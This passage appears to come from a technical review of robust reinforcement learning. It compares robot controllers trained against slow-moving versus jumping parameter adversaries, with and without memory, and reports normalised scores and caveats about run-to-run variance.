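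The paper compares controllers that observe only the current state, those that also observe the previous state and action, and those that observe the true parameters. It trains each kind with versions of two existing robust methods, M2TD3 and the method of Pinto and colleagues, in which the adversary moves slowly. The table gives average scores over the same five robots for the M2TD3 versions. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches TD3, a standard method without an adversary, and 1 matches M2TD3 with an adversary that may jump.

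| Controller | Slow adversary | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Slow-adversary training, current state only | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| The same, plus one past step | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| The same, plus the true parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

The cleanest comparison is between ordinary M2TD3 and its slow-adversary version that uses only the current state, because neither controller has a memory and they differ mainly in how fast the training adversary may move. Slowing the adversary during training raised the score from 1 to 2.90 against a slow adversary and from 1 to 2.91 on average over fixed parameters, while the score in the worst fixed case stayed about the same. Training against an adversary that can jump therefore made the controller too cautious for most conditions. This result shows an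 effect of the adversary's speed but provides little evidence about its memory.

The effect of the controller's memory is less clear. Giving the controller a memory of one past step lowered the five-robot average score against the slow adversary from 2.90 to 2.10. The drop came entirely from Humanoid, where the score fell from 4.02 to −1.42. The average over the other four robots rose from 2.62 to 2.98. With the method of Pinto and colleagues as the base, one past step raised the five-robot average from 1.46 to 1.78.

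### Learning the simulator during an episode

Domain randomisation trains a controller across many simulators with different physical parameters. If each episode uses one fixed draw of the parameters, a recurrent policy can work out from early movements which simulator it is in and adjust. This corresponds in practice to a controller with memory facing a fixed but unknown kernel. However, training usually maximises the average reward over the draws, so a policy may learn to do well in common simulators at the expense of rare ones.

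The fixed-parameter tests by Zouitine and colleagues come close to this situation. They ran each controller for five episodes at each of 1,000 combinations of the three parameters. Their domain-randomised controller had no memory, and one past step gives much less information than a recurrent network could collect over an episode, so the results do not show how well such a network would do.

Giving the controller one past step cut the M2TD3 score in the worst fixed case from 1.02 to 0.58, and giving it the true parameters cut the score to 0.39. Extra information should not hurt a perfectly trained controller, which could ignore it. The scores may have dropped partly because these controllers trained against moving parameters. Scores also vary widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 on Humanoid for the controller that sees the true parameters. Variation this large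 can hide any benefit of memory. A fair test would need to compare controllers with and without memory under the same adversary, training budget and range of parameters.
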